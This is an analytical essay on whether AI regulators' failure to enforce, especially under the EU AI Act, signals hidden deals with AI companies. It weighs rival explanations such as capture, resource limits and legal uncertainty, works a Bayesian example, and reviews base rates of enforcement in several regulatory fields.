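# Inferring Hidden Coordination from Non-Enforcement in AI Governance

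## What non-enforcement is and what could explain it

Non-enforcement occurs when a regulator fails or refuses to use its legal power against a suspected violation. The regulator may take no visible action, drop a case, or settle without a real penalty. All regulators do this some of the time. For example, tax authorities audit only a fraction of returns, and no police force stops every speeding driver.

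Non-enforcement attracts more suspicion than usual in AI governance, the laws, agencies and standards that governments use to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. A handful of companies build the most powerful models, and the governments that regulate them also want their products and investment. When a regulator takes no action against one of them after a reported breach, some observers infer a hidden agreement between the company and the regulator, or the regulator's political superiors, not to apply the law. They may be right, but there are at least four other possible explanations: the industry may have captured the regulator without any deal, or the regulator may lack resources, doubt its legal case, or be focusing on other matters.

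### The steps a regulator can take

What counts as inaction depends on what the regulator could have done. The European Union is a good example because its 2024 AI Act lists the available steps. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the Act's duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products. The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement.

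The mildest step is an informal question, which the company can choose not to answer. Before August 2026 the AI Office could do no more than this (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Now it can also send an information request for technical documentation, summaries of training data and other compliance records. A company can be fined just for refusing one (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

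The AI Office can investigate the model directly if the documents leave questions open or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedural rules. Evaluators may ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the same access that the company's own employees have. They may also require the company to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity.

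Under *Article 93* of the Act, the European Commission may then request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine, which *Article 101* caps at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

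The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of a breach, before opening a case. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded companies that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, however, the Commission had publicly gone no further than asking for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports an open letter in which campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines.

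The Commission also has up to five years after the conduct ends to fine a company. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. For a breach that ended in July 2026, the Commission could lawfully impose a fine as late as 2036. Four months without a fine is therefore too short a time to infer collusion.

### What looks like inaction from outside

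Several quite different situations give an outsider the same view, and it's worth separating them before asking about motives.

The regulator may be investigating in confidence. The Commission's procedural rules do not require it to announce that it has opened or closed a case, and the company under investigation cannot see the file until it receives the preliminary findings. For example, the AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This was the first use of its new powers, but the office looked idle until Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, publicly confirmed the requests on 29 August, as reported in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. The Commission never published the full list of recipients.

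The European Commission's complaint system is designed so that a complaint may go unanswered, so silence does not necessarily mean a brush-off. Only "downstream" companies, which build products on someone else's model, can formally complain that a model's developer has broken its duties. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) promises them a reference number, confidential treatment, and a notice if the complaint is ineligible or outside the office's remit, but no progress reports. Members of the public have a separate form, but the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* excludes complaints about the duties of model developers. A citizen who believes that a lab has neglected its safety duties therefore has no formal channel for saying so, and cannot point to an ignored complaint. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens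 three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes a secure inbox through which whistleblowers can follow a report's progress while staying anonymous.

The regulator may have dropped a case. The Commission closes a case by formal decision. If a downstream company's complaint started the case, that company may comment before the decision, but nobody else has a right to. The Commission can reopen a closed case if, for example, it based the decision on misleading information.

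A settlement without a penalty is harder to classify. A company can offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their behavior, without any authority finding that they broke the law. Such a deal may be lenient or may achieve more than a fine would, depending on what the company promised and whether anyone checks. If the promises are empty, the settlement is non-enforcement, even though it is publicly announced.

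Finally, the law, or the power to enforce it, may not yet be in force. The duties on model developers began to apply in August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not investigate, issue orders or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The lack of enforcement that year was therefore not leniency. Nor is the current lack of enforcement of the Act's rules on "high-risk" AI systems, which EU lawmakers have postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 (Help Net Security, 2026, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*).

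The definition of non-enforcement excludes inaction under a law without enforcement powers. A confidential investigation counts as non-enforcement only while it stays hidden. This is a little awkward but unavoidable, because the definition has to rely on what outsiders can see.

### The five explanations

Suppose the regulator has the power to act and really has held back. The table defines the five explanations and describes the company's part in each.

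| Explanation | What keeps the regulator from acting | The company's part |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden agreement | An undisclosed understanding with the company that the regulator will not apply the law | It is a party to the understanding |
| Regulatory capture | Industry influence that repeatedly turns regulation from the public interest toward the industry's | It works for this result, alone or with its industry, but needs no deal |
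| Resource limits | Too little staff, money, skill or access | None needed |
| Legal uncertainty | Doubt that the law covers the conduct, or that the regulator would win in court | None needed, though its lawyers may feed the doubt |
| Agenda choice | Attention that the regulator or government has put elsewhere, openly or by never taking up the issue | None needed |

A hidden agreement requires both communication and a shared commitment. The communication can be unwritten and pass through a go-between, and the commitment means that each side acts in reliance on the other. An official who goes easy on a company because she hopes to work there one day has promised nothing, and the company may not even know. A lobbyist who argues against an investigation has communicated, but if the official listens and makes up her own mind, nobody has committed to anything. Competition law makes the same distinction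 between a cartel and rivals who merely watch each other's prices.

Capture covers much of the non-enforcement that involves no hidden agreement. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, wrote on ProMarket that capture means regulation "consistently directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry. A single dropped case therefore cannot by itself amount to capture, though it can be the subject of a hidden agreement. Carpenter also treats capture as a matter of degree and suggests measuring the public interest by the statutes that a legislature has passed. Without such a benchmark, the legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom warns, people can describe almost any policy as being in the public interest. In *Corralling Capture*, Engstrom separates material capture, in which well-organized interests overpower scattered ones, from cultural capture, in which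 officials come to think like the industry. Cultural capture is very different from a secret deal, because the officials sincerely believe that they are doing their jobs. To establish capture, researchers look for a public-interest benchmark, a shift away from it toward the industry, and evidence that the industry's actions caused the shift.

The other three explanations require no influence from the company. One way to tell them apart is by what would lead the regulator to act. If the problem is resources, more staff would be enough. The Commission's AI enforcement team had 38 people when it was announced (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). If the problem is legal uncertainty, a court ruling or a clearer statute would help more than extra staff. For instance, the AI Act does not count a model as general-purpose while its developer uses it only for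 research or testing before release, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during internal tests. If the problem is agenda choice, the regulator already has the staff and the law it needs, and it would take a new minister or a scandal to make it act.

In practice these explanations overlap. A short-staffed agency has to choose which cases to bring, so a resource limit leads to an agenda choice, and somebody in government chose the agency's budget. Unclear law makes each case more expensive. Industry may have lobbied for both the small budget and the vague clause, in which case capture works through resource limits and legal uncertainty. A hidden agreement could exist alongside any of these, and officials who had made one would presumably cite the same ordinary reasons in public. Finding that an agency is understaffed therefore does not refute a secret deal, but it does make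 one less necessary as an explanation.

### Why regulators rarely have to explain themselves

In the United States, the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) is the main obstacle to using a court to uncover an agency's real reason for not enforcing the law. Prisoners whom Oklahoma and Texas had sentenced to die by lethal injection petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of the drugs, arguing that it had never approved them for executions. The FDA refused. Its commissioner replied that the agency's authority in the area was generally unclear, and that even with clear authority it could decline to act, because it usually pursued such cases only where it saw a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud. The prisoners sued and lost, then won on appeal, but the Supreme Court ruled against them.

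Justice William Rehnquist, writing for eight of the nine justices, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act and when courts may review them. The Act exempts from review decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion, and the Court held that judges should presume that a decision not to enforce is one of these. Rehnquist wrote that an agency deciding whether to act must consider not only whether somebody broke the law, but also whether its money and staff would do more good on a different case, how likely it is to win, how well the action fits its wider policies, and whether it has enough resources to act at all. He added that an agency that refuses to act is not using coercive power against anyone, and that its refusal resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict.

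Apart from whether there was a violation, the factors on that list are resource limits, legal uncertainty and agenda choice. The Court treated them as the normal business of an agency, which is fair, but an agency with something to hide could also cite them.

Congress can override the presumption by writing guidelines into a statute, as it did in a labor law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue after finding probable cause of a violation. European lawmakers also had to choose between requiring and permitting enforcement in 2026. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that one draft obliged the AI Office to open proceedings on reasonable suspicion and that the next draft merely allowed it to. In the United States, the Court also left open whether judges could review a general policy so extreme that the agency has abdicated its duties.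 Justice William Brennan, concurring, added that courts could still examine non-enforcement "in return for a bribe." But he expected proof of such circumstances before a court stepped in, and that proof would usually be in the files that review might have opened.

The standing rules, which decide who may sue, make non-enforcement harder still to challenge in court. According to *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025), a law review article, the Court has severely limited standing to challenge government inaction, though it has also suggested that agencies may not adopt policies that abdicate enforcement.

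Outsiders can sometimes get a letter explaining why an agency did not act. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who agreed with the result in *Chaney* but criticized the presumption as careless reasoning encouraged by an easy case, noted that the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to state its grounds when it denies certain written requests. An agency that nobody has petitioned has no such duty. The prisoners in *Chaney* had received a statement from the FDA. They offered no evidence that the agency's real reasons were different, and Marshall accepted it.

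Engstrom encountered the result when he studied the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue people who defraud the government. The Justice Department decides whether to join each suit, and those decisions were largely hidden from the public. Until he built the first large dataset of the cases, even the members of Congress who oversaw the department had no overall picture of what it was doing.

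## How much a regulator's silence should change one's mind

When a regulator's files are closed to the public, an outsider often knows only that months have passed without visible action. This makes a hidden agreement more probable, but usually very slightly, and probability theory provides a way to calculate the increase.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. An observer starts with the prior odds, meaning how probable she thinks one explanation is compared with another. She then asks how probable the evidence would be if the one explanation were true, and how probable it would be if the other were. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying this by the prior odds gives the posterior odds, which are the odds she should hold now:

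posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, for explanations A and B and evidence E, with P(A | E) standing for the probability of A given E:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

A likelihood ratio above 1 favors A, a ratio below 1 favors B, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

People often consider only half of the likelihood ratio. In *George v R* (2007), the English Court of Appeal reviewed Barry George's 2001 conviction for shooting the television presenter Jill Dando. Part of the evidence was a single particle of gunshot residue that a forensic scientist, Robin Keeley, had found in George's coat pocket about a year after the murder. The jury heard a great deal about how unlikely it was that the particle had got there innocently, but in Keeley's main evidence the prosecution never asked him how likely it was that a gunman's pocket would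 still hold one particle a year later. After the trial, a colleague got him to estimate both probabilities. Keeley put the chance of finding one or a few particles at 1 in 100 whether or not George was the killer. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and the court quashed the conviction.

### Why silence is weak evidence

A regulator's silence is probable under every explanation, so it changes the odds about as little as the particle did, which was improbable under either explanation.

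Silence can be strong evidence in other settings. If a man accused of an affair says nothing, most people conclude that he had one, because an innocent man would have denied it. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) argue in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* that silence is informative when the person wants the audience to believe something but is reluctant to lie. They tested this on 325 British participants, who read about a politician ignoring a question on whether the government's tax reforms had worked. Participants took the silence as a sign that the reforms had failed. They drew a stronger conclusion when the politician was the finance minister, who would know the answer, and when the question came up in a parliament where lying was illegal. A second experiment, about a man who would not say whether a colleague had misbehaved, only partly fitted the theory, perhaps because participants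 thought he might be silent out of loyalty.

Young and colleagues make an exception for people with a genuine reason not to speak, such as ongoing legal proceedings. Regulators are often in that position. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law. The state attorney general's office said it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny them, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The office could have given the same answer whether it had opened a case, closed one or never looked at the complaint. It does sometimes announce investigations, and that September it announced a separate one of OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Its silence about the February complaint therefore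 provides only a little information.

Enforcement is also slow. The US Securities and Exchange Commission took about 24 months on average to bring a case after opening an investigation, and more than 36 months when investigating a public company, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2019), a law firm's summary of the commission's annual enforcement report. On that timetable, six months of silence is normal even when a case is coming.

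So a regulator's silence should count as weak evidence. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) reach a similar view of arguments from missing evidence in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*. They argue that many textbook "fallacies" of this kind are legitimate but weak arguments.

### A worked example

The example below uses invented numbers. A credible group reports that an AI developer has broken the law, and an observer considers five explanations for why the regulator might not act. The explanations can overlap, so she counts any case with a secret understanding as a hidden agreement and sorts the rest by their main cause. She also assumes for now that these five explanations cover every case.

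She thinks a hidden agreement is rare and gives it a probability of 2%. She then estimates that six months of silence would be almost certain under a hidden agreement and slightly less likely under legal uncertainty, since a regulator that doubts its powers might publish guidance or ask a court to settle the point.

Then the observer also learns that the regulator's staff had a case ready, and that the agency's head dropped it against their advice after an undisclosed meeting with the company. She gives this a probability of only 0.30 if there was a hidden agreement, because a careful deal would probably have stopped the case much earlier. She gives it 0.01 if the regulator simply lacked resources, because an agency short of staff seldom finishes a case and then drops it.

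| Explanation | Prior | Probability of six months' silence | After the silence | Probability of the dropped case | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden agreement | 2% | 0.99 | 2.1% | 0.30 | 14.3% |
| Regulatory capture | 18% | 0.97 | 18.5% | 0.10 | 42.1% |
| Resource limits | 35% | 0.95 | 35.3% | 0.01 | 8.0% |
| Legal uncertainty | 25% | 0.90 | 23.9% | 0.04 | 21.7% |
| Agenda choice | 20% | 0.95 | 20.2% | 0.03 | 13.8% |

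She calculates the fourth column by multiplying each prior by the probability of silence next to it. For a hidden agreement, that is 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198. The five products add up to 0.9419, so she divides each by this total to make them sum to 100%. Six months of silence has raised the probability of a hidden agreement from 2% to 2.1%.

The dropped case should change the observer's mind far more. The same steps, starting from the fourth column, give a probability of about 14% for a hidden agreement and about 42% for capture. Capture is still more probable because it was already nine times as probable as a hidden agreement, and the new evidence is only three times as likely under a hidden agreement as under capture. The observer should now be much more suspicious of the regulator, but should still think there was probably no secret deal.

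Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend measuring the weight of evidence in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They cite I. J. Good's view that one decibel is about the smallest difference in belief that people can reliably judge, and they suggest about 30 decibels for evidence that is decisive between two explanations. Here the silence favors a hidden agreement over each rival explanation by 0.1 to 0.4 decibels, which is below Good's threshold. The dropped case favors a hidden agreement over resource limits by almost 15 decibels.

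### Which numbers matter most

The 2% prior is the easiest figure to dispute. The next table varies it, scales the other four priors so that all five still sum to 100%, and keeps everything else the same.

| Prior for a hidden agreement | After the silence | After the silence and the dropped case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 2.1% | 14.3% |
| 5% | 5.2% | 30.2% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 47.7% |
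| 20% | 20.8% | 67.2% |

In every row, the silence alone barely changes how likely the observer thinks a secret deal is. Someone who is 20% sure of a deal after seeing only silence must have been nearly that sure beforehand.

With the prior still at 2%, doubling the probability of the dropped case under a hidden agreement from 0.30 to 0.60 gives a final figure of 25%. Doubling the prior instead would have almost the same effect. But the probability of the dropped case cannot go above 1, and even at 1 the final figure is only 36%. The prior could be wrong by much more, because sensible people could differ about it by a factor of ten or more.

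The small probabilities under the other four explanations are also very uncertain. If honest but muddled agencies drop ready cases three times as often as the observer assumed, the probability of a hidden agreement ends up at 5% instead of 14%. The result therefore depends most on how common secret deals are and how often regulators look suspicious without one. Both are base rates, and researchers have measured some rates of inaction.

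### Mistakes in updating

**Comparing only two explanations.** If the observer had considered only understaffing and a deal, the same numbers would have left her 64% sure of a deal after the dropped case, instead of 14%. The difference comes entirely from leaving out capture, legal uncertainty and agenda choice.

Fairfield and Charman show the same thing with a 2005 reform in Chile that abolished a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield's explanation was that the president had publicly shamed the right-wing opposition over inequality during an election campaign. Members of the governing coalition told her that the right had blocked the same measure several times before. Fairfield and Charman judged that this testimony favored her explanation by 30 decibels over the theory that Chile's political institutions encourage consensus, because those institutions had not changed. It favored her explanation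 by only 3 decibels over the theory that the right's wealthy supporters no longer had much to lose. The strength of evidence therefore depends on which alternatives are compared, and a comparison of "a deal" with "no deal" groups very different alternatives under "no deal".

It is also a mistake to dismiss evidence because two explanations predict it equally well. Berger notes in *When ‘neutral’ evidence still has probative value* that a likelihood ratio of 1 makes evidence neutral only when one hypothesis is the negation of the other. Suppose the dropped case had a probability of 0.30 under both capture and a hidden agreement. It would not help the observer choose between them, but it would raise the probability of a hidden agreement from 2% to about 8% and that of capture from 18% to about 69%, while lowering the combined probability of the other three explanations.

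Many people misjudge evidence that fits two explanations equally well. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cross-Examining Our “Fixed Pie” Approach to Truth* describes three experiments by Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado. In one scenario, a chemical test had a 94% chance of coming back positive if a woman had handled explosives, and the same chance if she had handled playing cards. In only 40% of trials, participants who saw positive results correctly answered that the results supported both claims. Telling people that both explanations could be false helped only slightly.

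Counting related clues as independent can overstate the evidence. Suppose a newspaper reports the undisclosed meeting, and a month later a former official tells the observer the same story. If she treats this as a second, separate dropped-case observation and multiplies by the same numbers again, the probability of a hidden agreement rises from 14% to 44%, above that of capture. But the official may have simply read the newspaper. She should instead use the probability of the official's story given that the newspaper has already printed it, which may be nearly the same under every explanation. A seventh month of silence probably adds little for the same reason, since whatever caused the first six months probably caused that one too.

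She should also remember that she has only a report. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the evidence as "source S stated X", because the source may be mistaken or have its own motives. An official who lost an argument might describe an ordinary decision as a suspicious one. If such a story had an extra two-in-a-hundred chance of arising under each of the five explanations, the probability of a hidden agreement would reach only 10.5%.

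An observer who estimates the likelihoods only after a dropped case becomes public can easily overestimate how likely a secret deal was to produce that outcome. Had she written down her expectations beforehand, she might have thought of many other signs of a deal, such as a case that never opened or a quiet change to the rules, and would have had to divide the probability among them. In Case Assessment and Interpretation, the method that Keeley's colleague was developing, forensic scientists estimate how probable each possible finding would be under each proposition before they examine anything. Keeley went through this exercise only after George's conviction.

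Some observers treat both a regulator's silence and a fine as proof of a deal, reasoning that the regulator must have staged the fine to look independent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* traces this pattern to the witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, wrote in 1631 that judges took both a wicked life and a virtuous one as signs of witchcraft, reasoning that witches pretend to be good.

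When a regulator was very likely to stay silent anyway, its silence should change one's mind only slightly, while visible action can change it much more. This is because the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must equal the prior. In the worked example, the prior probability of a hidden agreement is 2%. The regulator has a 94% chance of staying silent for six months, which would raise that probability to 2.1%, and a 6% chance of acting visibly, which would lower it to 0.3%. The weighted average of the two is 2%.

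An observer can reasonably say that a corrupt regulator might impose a token fine, but she must then lower the probability she gives to silence under a deal. If she thinks such a regulator would stay silent only 80% of the time, six months of silence should lower her probability of a hidden agreement from 2% to 1.7%.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Nobody has measured most of these figures, so a critic can say that the calculation makes a hunch look rigorous. Fairfield and Charman, who advocate the method, concede much of this. They write that social scientists have no clear procedure for turning interviews and documents into probabilities, and that precise figures can disguise vague judgments. They also think that using ranges only moves the arbitrariness to the choice of endpoints. When the evidence is mixed, small changes in the inputs can reverse the answer.

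Their main reply is that numbers help people find out where they disagree. Two observers who reach 4% and 30% after the dropped case may discover that they read the evidence the same way and differ only in their priors. They could then look for base rates instead of arguing about the meeting. An analyst can also publish only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors, or rerun the calculation with different inputs to see which conclusions still hold. In the prior table, for example, capture stays more probable than a hidden agreement until the prior passes about 5.7%.

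Rough figures can be enough if their relative sizes are right. In George's case, the colleague who had prompted Keeley's estimates told the court that they were "ball park figures" and that what mattered was their relative magnitude. Even if the observer accepts only that the dropped case is most probable under a hidden agreement and least probable under resource limits, it must raise its probability for a hidden agreement and lower its probability for resource limits, whatever the exact numbers.

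The list of explanations may also be incomplete. *Bayes' rule, odds form*, an explainer that uses a murder mystery with three suspects, sets aside 8% for other hypotheses. The observer could do the same, perhaps for an ongoing confidential investigation. This would lower all five percentages without changing the odds between any two of them.

A regulator's silence is weak evidence of a hidden agreement, and showing this takes almost no guesswork. For six months of silence to raise the probability of an agreement from 2% to 10%, silence would have to be more than five times as likely with an agreement as without one. Since no probability exceeds 1, regulators without an agreement would have to take visible action within six months in more than four out of five cases, and enforcement records can show whether they do.

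## How often regulators do not act

Regulators take visible action in far fewer than four out of five cases. The table below gives an estimate from each of four fields.

*Data Protection Day* (2025) gives the share of data protection cases that ended in a fine. It was published by noyb, a campaign group that brings complaints under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Maine AFL-CIO's *55 Years After OSHA Opened Its Doors Trump Administration Attacks Workers Rights* cites an estimate of how long US workplace safety inspectors would need to visit every workplace once. The estimate comes from the latest annual report of the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much corporate fraud comes to light. *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) estimates the yearly chance that US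 authorities would indict a price-fixing cartel.

| Field | Numerator | Denominator | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection, Europe | Fines | Complaints to the authorities plus investigations they opened themselves | 2018–2023 | 1.3% |
| Workplace safety, US | Workplaces that inspectors could visit in a year | All workplaces the safety agency covers | Fiscal year 2025 | 0.5% (one visit every 191 years) |
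| Corporate fraud, US | Frauds that came to light | All frauds at large listed companies, including hidden ones | Late 2001 to 2003 | 33% |
| Price fixing, US | Cartels indicted in a given year | Cartels operating in that year | 1961–1988 | At most 13–17% |

### Why the denominator matters

These rates differ partly because they have different denominators. Suppose that companies break a law 1,000 times in a year and the public learns of 100 of these violations. The authority receives 200 complaints, one about each known violation and 100 about lawful conduct. It opens 20 cases and imposes five fines. The fines then amount to 0.5% of all violations, 5% of known violations, 2.5% of complaints and 25% of opened cases, so a critic and a spokesman for the authority could cite very different rates that are both accurate.

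An observer who has read a credible report that an AI developer broke the law needs to know how often regulators act on known violations. The rate for all violations is too low, because it includes those that nobody noticed. The rate for complaints is usually too low as well, because some complaints are unfounded. The rate for opened cases is too high, because regulators have already chosen the cases they think are worth pursuing. Almost nobody publishes the rate for known violations, since nobody keeps a list of them. She can only say that it probably lies between the rates for complaints and for opened cases.

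US workplace inspection shows how wide that range can be. In 2023, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 186 years, according to *10 Facts About the State of Workplace Safety in the US*, a fact sheet from the professional society ASSP. Yet OSHA inspected the workplace in 40% of formal complaints, a rate more than 70 times as high. Safety+Health's *AFL-CIO and OSHA Commemorate Workers Memorial Day* (2026) reports a newer AFL-CIO figure of 191 years, based on enforcement data from fiscal year 2025. Both the 186-year and 191-year figures measure whether OSHA has enough inspectors, and are little evidence of what happens after a worker reports a dangerous machine.

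Cross-border privacy cases in Europe have a similar gap. When a company operates in several EU countries, one national authority takes the lead and consults the others, an arrangement called the one-stop shop. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, a law firm's summary, records 1,299 of these procedures in 2025, 572 of which (44%) led to final decisions. Final decisions don't always include a fine, so this figure doesn't contradict noyb's 1.3%.

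A regulator's record can also look much better or worse depending on which cases are counted. ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* reports that critics of Ireland's privacy regulator said it had left 98% of its big-tech cases unresolved, while the regulator said it had resolved more than 600 of about 1,200 cross-border complaints.

### What the 1.3% leaves out

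noyb took its figures from the statistics of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the national authorities work together. Dividing fines by cases understates how often the authorities act, because they can also reprimand a company, order it to change its practices or ban it from using certain data. Spain's authority received 15,128 complaints in 2022 and imposed 378 fines, a rate of 2.5%. But the EDPB (2023) lists 774 Spanish decisions that year in which the authority used its corrective powers, about twice the number of fines. Measured against complaints, that is 5.1%, although some of the decisions may have come from investigations that the authority started itself.

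Settlements are harder to count. In 2023 the Irish regulator resolved 11,147 cases, of which 3,218 (29%) ended amicably and 19 (0.2%) ended in sanctions or fines, according to Euronews (2024). Some complainants who settled probably got what they had asked for, such as a copy of their data. Others may have settled for very little, and the totals do not separate the two.

The fine rate can also fall when the authority's behavior has barely changed. According to Captain Compliance's *Enforcement Trends in European Data Protection* (2026), Spain closed 326 proceedings with fines in 2025, only 14% fewer than in 2022, but it received 30,931 complaints. Its fine rate fell from 2.5% to 1.1%, mostly because complaints doubled.

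noyb's figures vary enormously between countries that apply the same law. Slovakia fined 6.84% of cases, followed by Bulgaria at 4.19% and Cyprus at 3.12%. At the other end were the Netherlands at 0.03%, France at 0.10% and Poland at 0.18%. The Slovak rate is more than 200 times the Dutch one, so a European average is a poor guide to any single regulator.

A low rate can also come from a deliberate style of enforcement. Compliance Week's *'Measured approach' or light-handed GPDR?* names the Netherlands and Estonia among the countries that prefer to guide companies and fine them only for demonstrable harm or egregious breaches. It also lists France among the keen enforcers, although noyb's table puts it second from the bottom. France brings few but large cases. In 2025 it imposed 84 fines worth €487 million in total, while Ireland imposed four, worth €531 million. Slovakia had the most fines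 that year, with 542.

noyb and the authorities draw very different conclusions from this record. Max Schrems, noyb's chair, says that the authorities have the means to enforce the law and often seem to act in companies' interests. noyb points out that the Dutch authority's budget rose by 62% between 2020 and 2024 without a significant increase in fines. In its survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a decision against their own company that included a fine would push its leaders toward compliance. The EDPB says that the authorities use their powers "whenever appropriate", and most of them report that they have too few resources.

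Both sides have an interest in the answer, since noyb brings many of the cases and the authorities are assessing themselves. noyb is right that a complaint very rarely leads to a fine, but the 1.3% figure doesn't explain why. Its comparison with traffic law is also weaker than it looks, because noyb contrasts Spain's 378 fines with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued in most of the country in 2022 but gives no figure for how often drivers sped. The percentage of speeding offences that led to a ticket might also be low.

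Outsiders usually see even less enforcement than the official statistics show. The *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) says that the law firm CMS's public database of GDPR fines had grown by 440 fully documented fines since the previous year's edition. National authorities reported 2,161 fines for 2025, according to GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*. The periods don't match exactly, but someone who relied on the database would have found roughly one fine in five. CMS explains that authorities in some countries don't routinely publish decisions because publication counts as a separate sanction. Some apparent non-enforcement is therefore unpublished enforcement.

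### Violations that nobody finds

Regulators cannot act on violations they don't know about. To estimate how much fraud stays hidden, Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers looked for other scandals among those clients.

The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large US companies. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They assumed fraud was equally common in both groups and that the extra scrutiny had exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients. The share of fraud that normally comes to light is then the rate of exposed fraud at the other companies divided by the rate at the former Andersen clients. Their best estimate was 33%, with a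 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

The first assumption looks reasonable. Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies in 1998–2000 on any of eight measures, and the two groups did not differ significantly in 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded. The second assumption is probably too strong. If some fraud stayed hidden even at Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate is below one-third.

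Exposure also does not mean that a regulator acted. Auditors, shareholders' lawyers and the companies themselves exposed many of these frauds. Dyck and colleagues note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued about 54 accounting enforcement releases a year between 2001 and 2014, compared with 220 securities class actions a year.

Bryant and Eckard estimated that authorities had a 13–17% chance of catching a cartel in any given year. They based this on how long known cartels had lasted, using 184 convictions that the US Justice Department won between 1961 and 1988. People sometimes misquote the figure as the share of cartels that authorities ever catch. At 15% a year, authorities would catch about 62% of cartels that ran for six years.

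Even this reading is too generous. As Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, point out, a cartel can end because the authorities discover it or because its members fall out. If d is the yearly chance of discovery and c the yearly chance of collapse, the share of cartels that survive each year is:

(1 − d) × (1 − c)

The lifespans of known cartels reveal this product, but not d and c separately. A yearly survival rate of 85% fits a 15% chance of discovery with no collapses, which would mean the authorities eventually catch every cartel. It fits a 1% chance of discovery and a 14% chance of collapse equally well, and then, on the simplest version of their model, the authorities catch only about 7%. Harrington and Wei conclude that the data on caught cartels cannot show how many escape. They add that many studies had missed this, including an earlier one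 by Harrington.

They also say that their analysis could apply to other illegal conspiracies. A secret deal between a regulator and a company can also end either quietly or through exposure, so counting the deals that scandals have exposed gives only a minimum for how common such deals are.

### How long action takes

Suppose that half of the cases in which a regulator eventually acts reach a visible step within 24 months, and that the chance of action is the same every month. Half of the remaining cases then stay silent through each further 24 months. The probability that the regulator is still silent after t months is:

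P(silent after t months) = 2^(−t/24)

At six months, this is 2^(−6/24), or about 84%. The next table shows how the figure changes over time. The last column describes a regulator that would act on only one such case in ten, with the same 24-month median when it does act.

| Months since the report | Regulator that will certainly act | Regulator that acts in one case in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84% | 98% |
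| 12 | 71% | 97% |
| 24 | 50% | 95% |
| 48 | 25% | 92.5% |
| 120 | 3% | 90% |

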